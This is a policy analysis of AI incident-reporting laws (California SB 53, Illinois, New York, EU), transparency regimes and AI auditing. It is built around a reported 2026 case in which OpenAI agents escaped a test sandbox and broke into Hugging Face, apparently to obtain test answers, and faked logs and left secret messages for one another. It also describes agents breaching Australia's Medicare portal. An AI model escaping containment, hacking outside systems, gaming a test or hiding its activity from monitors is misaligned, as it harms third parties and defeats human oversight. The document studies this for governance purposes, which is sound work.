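China's binding rules for AI companies apply mainly to services offered to the public. The Interim Measures require providers to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment if their services can shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures exclude research and development that does not reach the Chinese public, so they would not cover a test on an unreleased model. China's cybersecurity rules set very short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but the operator of the affected network has to make the report, so if somebody else's agents attack a network,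 the duty falls on the victim.

### How a duty to report incidents works

A duty to report incidents requires a company to tell an authority about certain events soon after they happen. The authority can then limit the damage, warn others who have the same weakness and, over time, notice patterns that no single company could see. The legislature has to decide who reports, to whom and how quickly, but its hardest choice is which events companies must report.

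A law can require reports only of events that cause harm. Deaths and injuries are relatively easy to recognise, and the authority has few reports to read, but it learns of a danger only after somebody has been harmed. Alternatively, the law can require reports of events that show a risk of harm, even if no harm follows. The EU's general data protection law takes roughly this approach. An organisation must report a leak of personal data within 72 hours unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The US chemical rule also requires companies to investigate near misses. Basing the duty on risk leads to more reports and more disputes, because someone has to judge what might have happened, and the company makes that judgement first.

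When a reporting deadline starts matters almost as much as how long it is. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and a cautious legal department might decide that discovery happens only when its investigation is complete. Illinois gives 72 hours from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

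Reporting an incident to the state also does not make it public. According to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page from the state's emergency office, Cal OES, developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. SB 53 exempts developers' reports from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary with the names removed. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a report may describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet, but it leaves other possible victims dependent on the office to warn them.

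### What happened to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's account, as reported in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company was testing how well its models could hack. It had deliberately turned off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and confined them to an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model.

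About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to Pho's article in Mission Local. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and announced it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only afterwards, and said so publicly within days of the announcement. When KQED reported the disclosure, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer or partner data.

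There were earlier warning signs. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but the outside researchers it later invited could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident in May, in which agents took over a German website. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to other organisations' systems.

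On 10 August, California legislators held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told them that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow's office receives the reports, so its interpretation matters, although a court could disagree.

### The attack under SB 53's four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. All of them involve a frontier model, so the reporting duty depends first on the computation threshold. If OpenAI used no more computation for these models than Anthropic did for most of its 2026 models, the duty would not have applied, however much damage the agents had done. The analysis below assumes that at least one of the models met the threshold.

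The first kind is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury". The agents broke into a company that stores many models, but the press accounts describe no tampering with a frontier model's weights and mention no injuries. The lack of injuries alone rules this kind out. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second version of the definition, in which damage to property is enough. If the reporting duty used that wording too, a costly theft of weights would be reportable even if it injured no one.

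The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The agents' conduct is close to two kinds that the definition mentions, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But nothing in the published accounts suggests damage on the scale the law requires. A fall in Hugging Face's market value would not count towards the $1 billion, because the law excludes lost equity from property damage.

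The third kind of reportable incident is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents for a time, but again no one was injured, so the loss was not reportable on this ground. It still would not have been if the agents had shut down a newspaper for a week without injuring anyone.

The office's position is harder to defend for the fourth kind, which requires no injury. This kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs and left secret messages for one another. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer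 to subvert its monitoring.

The exclusion for tests appears only in this fourth kind, and "this behavior" most naturally refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes that kind of test. A lawyer for the company could reply that a hacking test invites deception, because hackers routinely cover their tracks. That reading stretches the wording, though a court might accept it.

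It is less clear whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It did limited damage, and OpenAI had removed filters that normally restrain the models. But hundreds of agents had worked together to break into a real company, and some had hidden what they were doing. A developer could reasonably treat that as evidence that a much worse incident had become more likely. METR's report came out in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. The office was right about the first three kinds, but the later evidence gave it good reason to reconsider the fourth.

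### The office's reply and OpenAI's request

The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is fair as a general point, since the state does not need an AI safety report when a thief steals an engineer's laptop. But in this case the AI carried out the attack, and the victim was another company. A rule could cover attacks like this without covering stolen laptops.

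The reply also doesn't address how the office would find out about an incident. The developer is the first to decide whether an event qualifies, and it must give its reasons in the report. If it decides that the event doesn't qualify, it files nothing, and the state has nothing to review unless somebody else comes forward. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the office receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether there were no incidents or companies failed to report them.

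On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company proposed to define serious incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and, because of the word "could", some near misses. It probably would not cover Anthropic's accidental visa applications, since the model filled in a public form without breaking into anything. The definition therefore leaves out a type of escape that is harmless in itself but reveals the same weakness in containment.

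Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new AI safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. He also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. Neither measure could change what OpenAI had to report in July.

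SB 53 still gave the state another basis for enforcement, even if no one had been injured. A large frontier developer must follow its own safety framework, and breaking it carries the same penalty as failing to report an incident. The framework has to address models that circumvent oversight during internal use, so the attorney general could ask whether OpenAI had followed its framework. The strength of such a case depends on how much the company chose to promise. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

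### What other laws would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's final text supports him on reporting. It defined an AI safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acts on its own without a user's request or because technical controls fail critically. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk, but the absence of injuries would not have settled whether it had to report the attack.

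SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. An auditor might have noticed weak containment before July, though nobody can know that. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Two of the members of Congress who had opposed it, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said they had no regrets. Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level, but his argument is weaker because Congress has not acted in the two years since the veto.

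In his veto message, Newsom made a different objection, that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection has some merit, because SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. But Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold.

New York's law would have made little difference even if it had already been in force. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was close to SB 1047 and covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk. The final Act follows California's law more closely, so its 72-hour deadline would have applied only if the attack counted as a reportable incident. Illinois uses exactly the same four kinds of incident as California. If OpenAI had recognised a reportable incident on 16 July, when Hugging Face went public,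 it would have had until 31 July to report it in California and until 19 July in New York and Illinois. OpenAI went public within days anyway. A report would have been far more useful in May, when OpenAI first noticed irregular activity and Hugging Face still had time to prepare, but a definition based on injuries could not have required one then.

The EU's reporting duty is the hardest to apply. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents, which the AI Act defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The last is the most likely to apply to the attack, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. There would be a reasonable case for a report if the agents took Europeans'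 personal data, but probably not if they took only test answers.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets a five-day limit for first reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Office takes the code into account when it judges whether a provider has met its legal duties. The code may therefore reach further in practice than the Act's definition. It is also unclear whether the Act's duties applied to the unreleased model, since they generally begin when a model is placed on the market. The AI Office could not issue fines until 2 August, 17 days after Hugging Face's announcement.

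### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack, but the Australian government did not hear of the Medicare breach until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI’s Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

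The delay is the more serious problem. For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not check what the agent had seen, fix the weakness or decide whether to warn patients. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation holding the data to notify people of some breaches, but that organisation has to know about the breach first. Australia had no general AI statute that put a matching duty on the developer.

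California's law would not have helped. A breach with minor effects and no injuries would not count as any of the first three kinds of incident, and whether it counted as the fourth would depend on whether the agent had deceived OpenAI. Even a report to California might never have reached Canberra. SB 53 says the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but its list does not mention foreign governments or the victims. The Illinois law has almost the same list.

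### Missing laws and narrow triggers

Some of these gaps existed because there was no law. The UK, Australia and the US federal government had no general statute requiring an AI developer to report that its model had broken into somebody else's system. The three American state laws also did not require developers to tell the victim. This is surprising, because the victim can often do more than a regulator to limit the damage, and the developer may be the only party that knows whose system its agent entered. Legislatures would have to write a new duty rather than amend the definition of an incident. The duty would need an exception for cases where the police need a short period of secrecy.

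Elsewhere the law exists but applies too narrowly. In July 2026, California law required OpenAI to report critical safety incidents, but on the state's reading the attack did not meet the legal definition of one. Illinois has adopted the same definition and New York has moved towards it, so in 2027 there will be more laws and shorter deadlines but little change in which events count. The EU's definition also depends mostly on harm that has already happened. The American laws are narrowed further by the computation threshold, because models below it would not be covered even if the definition of an incident were wider.

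A rule could require developers to report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage there. They would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe first, although they would still need logs good enough to know that the access had happened. This wider trigger would bring in more reports, and an office that has to read hundreds of trivial ones may miss the important one, but the dozens of recent escapes that the Governor of California has mentioned are a manageable number.

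## Transparency: who must be told what

Hugging Face, California's emergency office and the public each needed different information about the July attack. Hugging Face needed technical details within hours to shut the agents out, while the public could wait weeks for an account of what had gone wrong. It therefore makes sense to define transparency as the availability of information about a system or organisation to a stated group of people. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) complain that people who call for openness about algorithms rarely specify who should receive the information. They argue that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people with the interest and skill to question it. An organisation could publish all its code and paperwork without helping its readers understand the system.

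### Four audiences and their decisions

| Audience | Decision the information should make possible | What the audience most needs |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Whether to use a system, and whether to press lawmakers for stricter rules | Where AI is in use, how it has failed, what companies have promised |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, order a change or stop an activity | Test results, internal uses, incidents, who approved what |
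| Affected person | Whether to challenge a decision | The fact that an algorithm played a part, the data it used, the reasons |
| Independent researcher | Whether a published claim is true, and what to test next | Test methods, the exact version of the model, details of the training data |

The information may concern the model, its tests, its uses, its failures or the organisation behind it. A company can disclose some of these and not others. For example, a developer might publish fifty pages of test results for a model without mentioning that its staff had been using the model for months.

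The timing of disclosure also depends on the decision. Someone refused a loan needs information afterwards, whereas a regulator that might want to delay a training run needs it before the run starts. Governments also need information to write better rules. *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may lock in bad policy and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. It presents California's SB 53 as partly a way to collect the missing evidence. The law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose how they do it, and gives public bodies some power to check that they do.

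### The main instruments

Model documentation describes a particular model, often in a model card that sets out how the developer tested the model and what its limits are. California requires large frontier developers to publish something similar. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, it must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

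A safety framework describes how a company intends to assess and limit risk across all its models. Because the company publishes it in advance, outsiders can later check the company's conduct against it. Under SB 53, a company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

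One commenter on the forum summary objected that SB 53's penalty for misleading statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to say less about it, especially in interviews and blog posts. Another replied that companies cannot stay entirely silent because some documents are compulsory. Both are probably right, since the law guarantees a minimum of disclosure and may discourage some candour beyond it, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

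Public registers list the algorithms that government bodies use, with a standard entry for each. They are most useful to people who would not otherwise know that an algorithm had affected them, and to journalists looking for patterns. Confidential reports go only to an agency, which makes them suitable for details that could help an attacker.

### What AI companies disclose

The most systematic measurement of company disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing, 30 concern the model and its tests, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to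 report on themselves, gathered information by hand for six companies and let companies clarify their practices.

The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were least open about training data, computing, how people use their models and how the models affect the economy. They disclosed more about tests, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so researchers cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

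The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell sharply, but the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the averages are not directly comparable. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, and it was one of the six companies for which the researchers had to find the information themselves. Withdrawn disclosures are better evidence of decline. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

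The large developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid embarrassment but gain little from being unusually open. This is plausible, and it implies that publishing a ranking will raise the worst scores more than the average. The scores predate SB 53, so they mostly reflect what companies chose to reveal. The index does not measure whether anyone acted on a disclosure.

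### What governments disclose about their own algorithms

The UK government launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. The standard gives public bodies a template for describing an algorithmic tool and a public website for posting the record. It was optional until the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy*, published in December 2024, set out which organisations and tools the requirement covers.

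Publication of records was slow at first and then sped up. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported in May 2025 that central government had published 26 records over the previous few months, and that devolved and local bodies had published 10. By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article also says that the government met its target of publishing a record by the end of 2025 for every tool covered by the rules and identified by departments by March 2025.

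That is full compliance with a narrow target. The target left out any tool that a department found or bought after March, and the public bodies attached to departments, many of which the requirement covers. It also relied on departments to identify their own tools. An outsider cannot calculate a compliance rate from 125 records without an independent count of the tools in use.

The number of records is also a poor guide to their importance. One record describes the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts, and another describes a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows bodies to withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process. The worry about gaming is strongest for tools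 that detect benefit fraud, where mistakes can also do claimants the most harm. A register could therefore be nearly complete and still omit the most important entries.

Since February 2025, Australia's federal government has required departments and agencies to publish statements on their use of AI. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many of these bodies failed to make the statements easy to find or informative. A transparency rule therefore needs somebody to check whether people can use the statements, which is much harder than checking whether they exist. Britain's Government Digital Service says in *Working in the open* that it analysed published ATRS records in March 2026 to judge how well they increase public understanding and trust. Asking people who had read the records would test this more directly.

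### Seeing a system and governing it

*Seeing without knowing*, by the media scholars Ananny and Crawford (2018), is the best-known critique of transparency as a route to accountability. They set out the reasoning behind most calls for openness, which is that outsiders can observe a system, come to understand it, and then govern it. They then describe ten limitations of transparency that together weaken every step of this reasoning.

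Observation can fail because an organisation buries the important document among thousands of trivial ones, or because the system changes after outsiders have looked at it. Understanding can fail even with complete access. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could see the whole system but could not say precisely where the error arose. Governing can fail because the people who understand a problem have no power over those who caused it. Data brokers, who trade in personal information, have for example stayed in business despite years of public exposure. Transparency also burdens individuals, who must find, interpret and act on the information, usually alone.

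Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system as well as inside it, by studying the people, institutions and data around the code and asking who has the power to change them. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how often transparency fails. They argue convincingly that disclosure is not enough, without claiming that it is unnecessary. A regulator does not always need to understand a system's inner workings. If a hiring filter rejects qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men, a regulator can ban it without knowing which of its internal numbers cause the disparity.

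The critique applies well to models with public weights. Anyone can download such a model and inspect it about as fully as an outsider can. But just loading a model with a trillion two-byte weights takes 2,000 gigabytes of memory, or 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $50 an hour, which a university can afford but few citizens would pay. The skill to test the model properly is scarcer than the computing power.

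The weights also reveal little about the training data, the developer's own tests or who uses the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released the weights of their main models, but averaged only 30 on the transparency index. IBM and AI21 Labs also released theirs and averaged 81, so a company can publish weights and still be open about the rest. Public weights still help independent researchers a great deal, because they can run tests without the developer's permission. But if they find something dangerous, publishing the finding does not recall the copies already downloaded.

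California's incident reports go to an agency that can pass them to the attorney general, who can sue. This puts the information much closer to enforcement than publishing a model's weights does. But the reports are exempt from the public records law, so voters cannot tell whether the agency acted on a serious one.

Ananny and Crawford are right that whether the people who see information have the power to act on it matters more than how many people see it. A confidential report to a capable agency may prevent more harm than a public document that nobody reads. But secrecy makes the agency itself hard to oversee. California could reduce this problem without revealing weaknesses by publishing how many reports arrived, how long each company took to file and what the office did next. It could also name the companies once they had fixed the fault, because legislators would want to know if one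 developer accounted for most of the incidents.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that disclosure reveals their work to competitors. A developer that spends heavily to find a better training method has a fair reason to keep it private, and investors might fund less research if rivals could copy every result. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that the leading laboratories could do the same, because IBM sells mainly to other businesses and does not depend on having the most capable model.

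The objection also applies to less information than companies sometimes suggest. A rival learns little of value from a whistleblower policy or a list of past failures. Even a real secret is a reason to withhold information from competitors, not from a regulator. Medicines regulators routinely read manufacturing details that rival drug companies never see.

Security is a stronger objection, because the harm falls on outsiders as well as the company. A detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone else's agent do the same. Attackers can also read a public register, and Kemper and Kolkman note that publishing all of an algorithm's code may help people abuse it. Unlike a trade secret, a security weakness can often be fixed, and then there is less reason to hide it.

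### The cryptography findings of 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography.

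Full publication could have done serious harm here, because banks, hospitals and governments cannot replace their encryption quickly. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have unusual technical resources, plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. Until an organisation has switched, a published method might let strangers read its data or impersonate it.

Anthropic had published other cryptographic findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk and let outsiders check the work. The two companies also withheld far less in December than "restricted" may suggest, since they told everyone that a problem existed and what to do about it.

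Partial disclosure also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum methods, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The published attack was unrelated to the weaknesses disclosed privately, which probably added to the confusion.

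The public also cannot check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they withheld the dates. In their statement, the companies name only the US government as a recipient, although people in every country rely on the same encryption. A discovery of this kind fits none of the four types of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supports careful disclosure, with publication delayed when defenders need time, but opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries may make the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The argument also implies a limit on secrecy. Cryptographers trust a method because many independent people have tried and failed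 to break it, and they cannot learn from an attack they never see.

### Disclosure in tiers

Tiered disclosure means giving each audience the detail it needs to make its decisions, and releasing more as the danger passes. In the cryptography case, the public would learn which kinds of encryption are weak and how urgent the problem is. Organisations that run vulnerable systems would also get advice on what to replace first. A few independent cryptographers would read the mathematics in confidence and publish their verdict on how serious the problem is. A public authority would see everything, including the dates.

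Outside experts can sometimes confirm a claim without learning the method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. If the attack is secret, the experts could instead supply their own keys and ask the company to break them. This test would not work for a result that only makes an attack somewhat faster in theory, as with AES. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts often still have to judge whether it proves the right theorem.

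The main danger of tiered disclosure is that whoever holds the secret also decides who may see it. A company might call an embarrassing failure a security risk, and an agency that had ignored a warning might agree. Requiring a public reason for each restriction would help, as would giving a second body, such as a court or a legislative committee, the power to overrule the restriction.

Restrictions also need an end date, which is difficult to set for encryption. Even after every organisation had switched, publishing the method would let anyone who had recorded older encrypted messages read them. Waiting for the last organisation to switch could take indefinitely long. A fixed date, which the second body could extend for stated reasons, would at least give slow organisations a reason to hurry.

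## Auditability: what an independent examiner needs

Some facts about AI systems have to stay secret for a while, so the public often cannot check a company's claims directly. An independent examiner can read the evidence in confidence and report whether the claims hold up. A system and its operator are auditable if such an examiner can check claims about them against a standard. This differs from openness, because a developer that publishes long accounts of its safety work is still hard to audit if it keeps no logs. A secretive developer with good records may be easy to audit once an examiner has access.

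### What makes an examination an audit

An audit starts from a stated claim and ends in a verdict. Suppose a developer claims that models under test cannot reach the internet. An auditor would define what counts as reaching the internet, inspect the network and its logs, and conclude that the claim is true, false or unsupported.

An evaluation measures something, such as how often a model succeeds at hacking tasks, whether or not the company has made a claim about it. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A red team that gets a model onto the internet disproves the developer's claim that it can't get there, but a failed attempt shows only that those testers couldn't do it in the time they had. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit and becomes outdated when the system changes,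 which can happen within weeks for an AI model.

AI companies use these words loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. That is close to the definition of an audit but mentions no standard. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, has said it does not claim to have audited anything.

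One of METR's reviews nevertheless comes close. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks Anthropic's public statements about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review has a claim, a standard and a verdict, although Anthropic wrote both the claim and the standard.

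### From the claim to the consequence

A company's claim has to be specific enough that an auditor could find it false. No auditor could fail a company on a claim as vague as "taking containment seriously". As in any accountability relation, the standard has to exist before the examiner starts work.

Examiners usually arrive after the event, so they depend on retained records. AI is unusual in that the system under examination may alter those records. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A developer therefore has to store logs where its models cannot write to them. It also has to keep old versions of a model, or nobody can reproduce what they did.

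The examiner then needs access to those records and the competence to interpret them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for expertise in how tests of advanced models go wrong. Few people have this expertise, and many of them have worked for the companies they would examine or might want to, so it is hard to find examiners who are both competent and independent. The page defines independence as holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. A stricter definition would also cover who picks the examiner and who can dismiss them.

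An auditor needs freedom to publish, but can do the job by reporting in full to a regulator and in summary to the public. If the company can suppress unfavourable verdicts, outsiders learn nothing from a favourable one, because they cannot know how many unfavourable ones it suppressed.

Finally, someone has to be required to act on the audit's findings. If the auditor finds that models can reach the internet, the company should have to fix the network or stop the tests, and an outside authority should be able to require it to. Voluntary audits of AI companies mostly lack this requirement to act, and New York City's experience with hiring tools shows that legally requiring audits does not guarantee it either.

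### What each level of access can establish

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels of access that most later work uses. With black-box access, the examiner sends the model questions and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. With white-box access, the examiner can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as training data, documentation, code and the company's own test results.

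Queries alone can prove that a model has a fault, because one bad answer is enough, but they cannot prove that it has none. If an examiner asks a model n randomly chosen questions and sees no failures, the examiner can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean answers, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3,000 failures a day on a service that handles 10 million requests daily. This limit holds only if the test questions resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way when its input looks like a test.

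Access to a model's internals helps most with finding hidden abilities. A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to, and an examiner can check by retraining it or removing the refusals. Casper and colleagues argue that companies could allow such work without handing over the weights, for instance through a special interface or on company premises. METR (2026) had an intermediate level of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning, the working text a model produces before its answer.

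That evaluation appeared on 26 June. In July, agents running the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR had examined the model, but the attack also depended on a flaw in OpenAI's containment, which questioning the model would not have revealed. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, observes more generally that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release, and that many depend on the company's controls and procedures as much as on the model.

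An examiner can settle questions about those procedures only through documents and staff. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The internal documents are probably the most valuable of these, because nobody wrote them for the examiner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of its report, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Even with unlimited queries, an outsider would never have found that difference.

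Written answers are weaker evidence than records. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR said that OpenAI's replies to a checklist had made it more confident that test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. Such replies help an auditor decide what to look at, but they are still claims, and the auditor would want the records behind them.

| Access | Can establish | Cannot establish |
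|---|---|---|
| Queries only | That a fault exists, and roughly how often it appears in the test | That a fault is absent, or how the company uses the model |
| Model internals | Whether refusals hide a dangerous ability; some causes of a fault | Whether staff monitor the model or contain it |
| Documents and staff | What the company knew, who approved what, whether it followed its own rules | How the model will behave in situations nobody recorded |

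### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the pollution regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different auditing arrangement in an experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, followed new rules for two years, while the rest carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second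 year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some firms audited plants under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement cannot have come only from better auditors.

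The plants also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another). Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports changed behaviour because they reached an authority that could close a factory. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

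The trial changed several things at once, so we cannot tell from it how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. A second engineer can check a pollution reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent examiners may reasonably disagree about whether an AI model is dangerous. I expect this makes the auditor's incentives matter more in AI audits, since a vague standard leaves more room for a convenient answer.

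Illinois's new audit law addresses only part of this problem. It forbids a developer to make the auditor's pay depend on the result, but a Gujarat plant could pressure its auditor without such a clause, because it could hire a different one the next year. As long as a developer picks its own auditor and can replace it, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. A law could borrow the lottery, the central pool and the repeat checks, although the lottery would do little with only a handful of qualified firms.

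### A hiring law with few published audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit but leaves most of the other conditions weak. Since July 2023, the city has allowed employers to screen candidates with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool.

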